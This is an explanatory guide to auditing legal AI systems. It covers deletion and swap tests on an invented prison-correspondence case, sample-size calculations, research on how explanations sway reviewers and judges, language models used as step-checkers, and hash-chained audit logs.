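The result also depends on the threshold. Switching off the top 1% made performance collapse on nearly every task, while switching off the top 0.3% had a specific effect for only some combinations of model and task. The researchers chose 0.5% because the pattern was clearest there.

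A better version of the experiment would count unusable answers separately and compare legal and non-legal questions in exactly the same format. It could also weaken the neurons instead of silencing them. To help trace a conclusion, it would have to test individual steps of legal reasoning, not just performance on a whole benchmark. A builder needs to know whether some component is responsible for applying the necessity test, and finding a neuron that matters for Swiss exam questions in general doesn't show that.

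### Who can open the model

All of these methods need the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5 and Gemini as proprietary and Llama as open. A law firm that uses GPT-5 over the internet can delete F4 or swap the article, but only the provider can run a probe or a patching test, and the firm would have to trust the provider's report of the result.

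Studying an open model instead doesn't solve the problem, because results from GPT-OSS-20B don't describe GPT-5, even though both come from the same company. Zhang and Ashley had to report a separate list of features for each of their three models, because a feature's number identifies it only within one autoencoder. Onami and colleagues found the influential neurons mostly in the middle layers of the Gemma models but in the attention components of Llama and GPT-OSS. A new version of the same model may also need its own search.

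A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can use all four methods, and so can the builder of an Article 8 classifier, because both have the model's weights. The work takes specialist skill, and ready-made sparse autoencoders exist only for some models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma. Anyone who adds a result from these methods to a trace should record the model version, layer and token positions, and claim only what the method can show. For example, a probing result can support the statement "A probe read 'no suspicion required' from layer 18", but not "The model considered proportionality".

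## Running an audit and deciding whether to rely on the trace

A law firm can carry out most of an audit without seeing inside the model. Looking up a citation takes minutes and may be enough to fail an answer, so it should come before legal review, which takes hours and is expensive.

| Step | In the prison case | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and the standard | Decide whether the system will find sources, draft opinions or assist a judge, and write down the pass marks | The firm or court that will use it |
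| 2. Sample cases | Draw cases like those the system will handle, and have a lawyer write down the correct answers first | Firm, court or outside auditor |
| 3. Check sources | Look up Article 8, *Jankauskas* and the right version of the prison rule | Anyone with a law library and the case file |
| 4. Delete facts | Remove every copy of F4, then an unrelated passage of similar length | Anyone who can edit the input and rerun the system |
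| 5. Swap authorities | Ask about Article 3 instead of Article 8, and reword the original question as a control | The same people |
| 6. Have lawyers review | Judge whether the facts and authorities support the conclusion | Lawyers who did not build the system |
| 7. Decide | Compare the results with the pass marks from step 1 | The firm or court |
| 8. Record | Store the inputs, outputs, test results and decision | Developer and user, each for their own part |

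The developer can run the most thorough tests but also has the most to gain from a good result. For a high-stakes use, an outside auditor is a better choice if the auditor picks the cases. If a commercial tool finds its own sources, a firm may be able to change only the article named in the question, not the retrieved text. A court should test on closed cases, because a judge who deleted facts and swapped articles in a pending case would have several verdicts to choose from.

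### Fixing the use

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates *trust*, an attitude towards a tool, from *reliance*, which means acting on its output. Lawyers' professional duties concern reliance. The paper cites Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, under which the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". An audit can supply that basis, but a survey showing that lawyers like the tool can't.

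The pass marks should reflect what happens after the system answers. If a solicitor will read every cited judgment anyway, a tool that finds the right cases but often gets the verdict wrong may still save her time. A tool for the public should have to meet a much higher standard. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who had asked language models for legal advice. Only a minority checked the advice by comparing several models, and some people acted on it just because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. That comparison is a weak check, since different models can make the same mistake.

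### How many cases the audit needs

Suppose a firm collects 100 sets of facts like those in the prison case, where the state violated Article 8 but not Article 3. A perfect system would change its verdict in all 100 when the tester swaps the articles. This one does so in 62. For an observed share *p̂* in *n* cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

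With an observed rate of 0.62 and a sample size of 100, the margin is just under 0.10, so the true rate is probably between about 52% and 72%. The bottom of that range is barely better than tossing a coin for each answer.

Suppose both answers are correct in 55 of the 62 cases and both are wrong in the other 7. Each of the 38 cases where the verdict stayed the same has one correct answer, so 148 of the 200 answers are correct, or 74%. A system with that accuracy and independent errors would also change its verdict in about 62% of cases, so the audit shows that the system's verdicts are too unreliable to use, but not that it ignores the law.

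The 38 unchanged verdicts may be more informative. If the system answered "violation" both times in 33 of them and "no violation" both times in only 5, it leans towards finding violations whichever article the question names. An even split would look more like ordinary mistakes.

With only 30 cases, the margin for a rate near 50% is about 18 points. An observed 62% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 45% to 79%, so the firm couldn't rule out accuracy no better than chance. Halving the margin from 10 points to 5 would take four times as many cases, or about 400. Results for subgroups are also less precise than the overall result. If the 100 cases cover four areas of law equally, each area has 25 cases and a margin of up to 20 points.

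The formula fails when a check finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose the firm checks one citation from each of 100 answers and finds that all 100 citations exist. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 3%. A firm that relied on 5,000 such citations a year could still encounter about 150 invented ones. If the firm checked only 30 citations and found no failures, the upper bound would be about 10%.

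These calculations account only for sampling error, and they assume that the cases are independent and resemble future work. A hundred complaints about the same prison rule count as closer to one independent case than to a hundred, and ten runs of the same case don't count as ten cases. If the provider replaces the model, the firm has to test again.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gives auditors a reason to test high-confidence answers as well as low-confidence ones. It tested three tools on 60 problems in Indian contract law, where the legislature had changed the rules on making a party perform a contract. The rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. Meta AI often applied the old law while reporting an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. ChatGPT made only 4 high-confidence errors in 60 problems, so its true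 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Legal review is the step where a trace can do harm, because a good explanation may lead the reviewer to stop checking. There are few studies of this effect in law, and many of the older ones are about highlighted text.

The studies from 2020 to 2022 are now mostly of historical interest. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted legal decisions and highlighted the case text with the largest attention weights. In a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) called the approach ineffective for decision support. He proposed predicting legally meaningful facts first,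 then predicting the outcome from those facts. For example, in a dispute over a web address, the first stage might find that the address contains the whole of someone's trademark. A reader can dispute that finding more easily than a highlighted word.

In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), people reviewed machine-written summaries of legal documents significantly faster with highlights based on attention scores, but not with highlights from a method for attributing the summary to its sources. Speed alone is a doubtful benefit, because a reviewer who reads only the highlighted passages will finish sooner but may miss an error elsewhere.

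In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) measured trust by whether people could predict when a model would be right and when it would fail. They divided 180 students into nine groups, eight with different kinds of explanation and one with none. Five groups saw maps that highlighted parts of an image, and they did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. The maps also didn't help them tell a reliable model from a less reliable one. Counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have led to a different prediction, worked significantly better.

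The title overstates the finding. The model classified photographs of birds, and the "attention" maps came from methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, not from a language model's attention weights. Still, counterfactual explanations did better than the maps, which is some reason to tell a lawyer that the verdict changes without the prison rule instead of showing her the rule with shading.

#### Written explanations

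The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students answer prescribing questions with advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the reasoning for it.

Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall. Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to the model writing equally persuasive explanations for good and bad advice. The harm was greatest for highly competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, whose accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the advice was wrong.

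Explanations of wrong recommendations lowered the students' accuracy by 6.6 points when the model gave probabilities, such as "70% B, 30% A", compared with 3.1 points when it simply recommended B. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations selectively, for example only when the model is highly confident. This would be hard to adopt in law because some people have a legal right to an explanation, and because the Indian results suggest that a legal AI system's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

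Law students may be a closer match for junior lawyers. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz with about 100 upper-level students. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study compared those who had AI from the start with those who had it only as a final editor. AI improved the students' work by 50–70% when they synthesised legal materials. Those students also did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without AI, which is evidence against the fear that AI always weakens independent reasoning.

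In the last task, students revised a memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. A firm that runs every finished opinion through a model could therefore make its best work worse. The study didn't test whether students could detect an unfaithful trace.

#### Judges

Most studies of judges concern risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, calls the effect of these tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions "modest or nonexistent". In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported by the Harvard Gazette (2024), a judge rejected an AI system's bail recommendations in 30% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the judge was right to reject them. A score is also much less persuasive than a page of legal argument.

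It would also be risky to assume that another court would respond the same way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm as partly dependent on the design of the experiment, such as which cases come with a recommendation. To learn how its own judges react, a court has to measure their responses under its own working conditions.

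#### Organising the review

These findings support having the reviewer write down her own answer before she sees the system's. *Man and machine* lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one receives, among judges' biases. Writing her answer first also leaves a record of whether the trace changed her mind.

The auditor should then mix some wrong answers with good explanations into the review. An 80% rate of agreement with the correct answers means little by itself, because a lawyer who accepts everything from a system that is right 80% of the time scores the same as one who judges each answer carefully and is right 80% of the time. The auditor should therefore measure separately how many of the right answers the lawyer accepts and how many of the wrong ones she catches.

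In a Wharton School experiment reported by Scientific American, feedback on each task and cash for correct answers made participants less likely to defer to faulty AI, but didn't stop them from doing so. People may also lack training. In the survey part of *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 81.6% of respondents knew that citing invented cases could put them in contempt of an Indian court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

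### Using language models as judges

A language model can review thousands of traces in the time a lawyer needs for a few. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well language models review mathematical solutions. They took 450 correct solutions and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. In one test, the model received the earlier steps and had to decide whether the next one followed. In another, it received the whole solution and had to identify the bad step.

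| Judge | Bad steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Bad step correctly located | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most bad steps but raised nearly three times as many false alarms as o4-mini. If 100 of 1,000 steps are bad, a judge with o4-mini's rates flags 92 bad steps and about 94 sound ones, so roughly half its warnings are wrong. When given whole solutions, the judges reported errors in 40–55% of those that had none.

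The judges also overrated completeness when steps were missing. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of the solutions, the judges still gave average completeness scores of about 3 out of 4. The reference score was 2.17, though it came from GPT-4.1, which could see the missing steps, and not from a human. Judges might also overrate the completeness of a legal trace that jumps from the facts to "therefore the reading was disproportionate".

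These models are from 2025 and the test used mathematics, so the exact rates won't carry over to law with current models. The steps that o4-mini judged correctly contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it got wrong, and legal reasoning has almost none, which suggests that law could be harder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both candidates and graders in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They report invented content, incorrect citations and weak argument, and want legal experts to work closely with the technical teams.

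Mittal and Arike test only whether judges can tell if each step follows and whether any steps are missing. An auditor still needs the deletion and swap tests to determine whether the text describes what produced the answer.

A firm can use a model to decide which traces lawyers read first. The firm should first plant errors in some of its own cases and count how many the model catches and how many false alarms it raises. Lawyers should also read a random sample of the traces that the model passed. If they find no fault in 100 of those, the 3% upper bound applies again.

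### Deciding what the output is good for

The checks can disagree, and the combination of results is more useful than an average score.

| Result | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source is sound, but the verdict doesn't change when a different authority requires it | The verdict may not depend on the source, or the system misjudges one of the authorities | Use the output as a search lead: read the source and disregard the verdict |
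| The verdict depends on a legally irrelevant fact, such as nationality | The system may be right in this case and wrong in the next for no legal reason | Reject the output and tell the developer |
| Lawyers find the rationale convincing, but removing it has no effect | The reasons may be good law, but they probably didn't produce the verdict | Require independent reasoning before anyone adopts the conclusion |
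| The system passes every check | There is evidence for relying on this version for this use, within the margins of error | A firm can use it as a search lead and first draft with lighter checks. A court still needs independent reasoning |

The system in the invented audit belongs in the first row. If its citations are good, the firm can use it to find Strasbourg judgments about prisoners' letters, but should ignore its conclusion about who wins.

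For the third row, the tester should first make sure she removed every copy of the facts in the rationale. If the verdict still doesn't change, a lawyer can check the argument about the prison rule and present it as her own, but not as the system's reason.

If a verdict depends on a legally irrelevant fact, good results elsewhere don't make up for it. For example, if changing the applicant's nationality flips the verdict, the verdict is unsound even if all the citations are correct and the reviewers admire the reasoning.

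An audit of 100 cases also can't show for certain whether the system will be right in case 101. A system that is right 95% of the time will still give some clients a wrong answer with a trace that looks sound. For an important case, the firm should run the deletion and swap tests on that case as well. Even if the system passes, the judge must still do the weighing herself and give reasons for necessity that she is prepared to defend, whatever the draft contained.

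### What to log

An applicant may challenge a conclusion two years after the system produced it, when the model, the prompt and the legal database have all changed. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a dated record that covers both technical events and human decisions, including who approved a system, for what use and on what conditions. Applied to the prison case, the log should contain:

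- the exact model version, its provider and the date and time of the run
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions that the user doesn't see
- the case file as the system received it, with any pages it cut off
- each source as retrieved, with its version, the search that found it and the name and date of the database
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model used and which tools it could call
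- the complete output, any test results and the software that ran the tests
- the reviewer's name, her answer before and after seeing the trace, and her reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

The log has to show whether anyone altered it later. Ojewale and colleagues do this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data and that changes if the data change. For entry *r*<sub>*t*</sub>, the fingerprint is

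$$h_t = \mathrm{SHA256}(r_t, h_{t-1})$$

where SHA256 is a standard fingerprinting function and *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the reviewer's name in entry 40, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards, however. Digital signatures, or copies of the fingerprints lodged with an outside timestamping service, make this much harder to hide.

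A complete log would include the applicant's medical letters, but for privacy reasons a widely accessible log shouldn't contain them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging fingerprints and redacted summaries of such material, with links to fuller records under stricter access. The firm still has to keep those fuller records, because it can use a fingerprint to prove that a stored copy of the prison rule is the one the system used, but not to rebuild a lost copy.

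The paper tests the idea only as a small open-source program, so it isn't yet clear how well auditors or courts would work with such logs. It states that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log identifies the model version, the prompt and the person who approved the launch, but the bank still has to investigate why the customer got that advice.

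To find out whether F4 contributed to a past answer in the prison case, the firm would have to restore the logged input, delete F4 and run the same model again. Nobody can do this if the provider has since withdrawn the model, so the firm should test important answers when it receives them and log the results.
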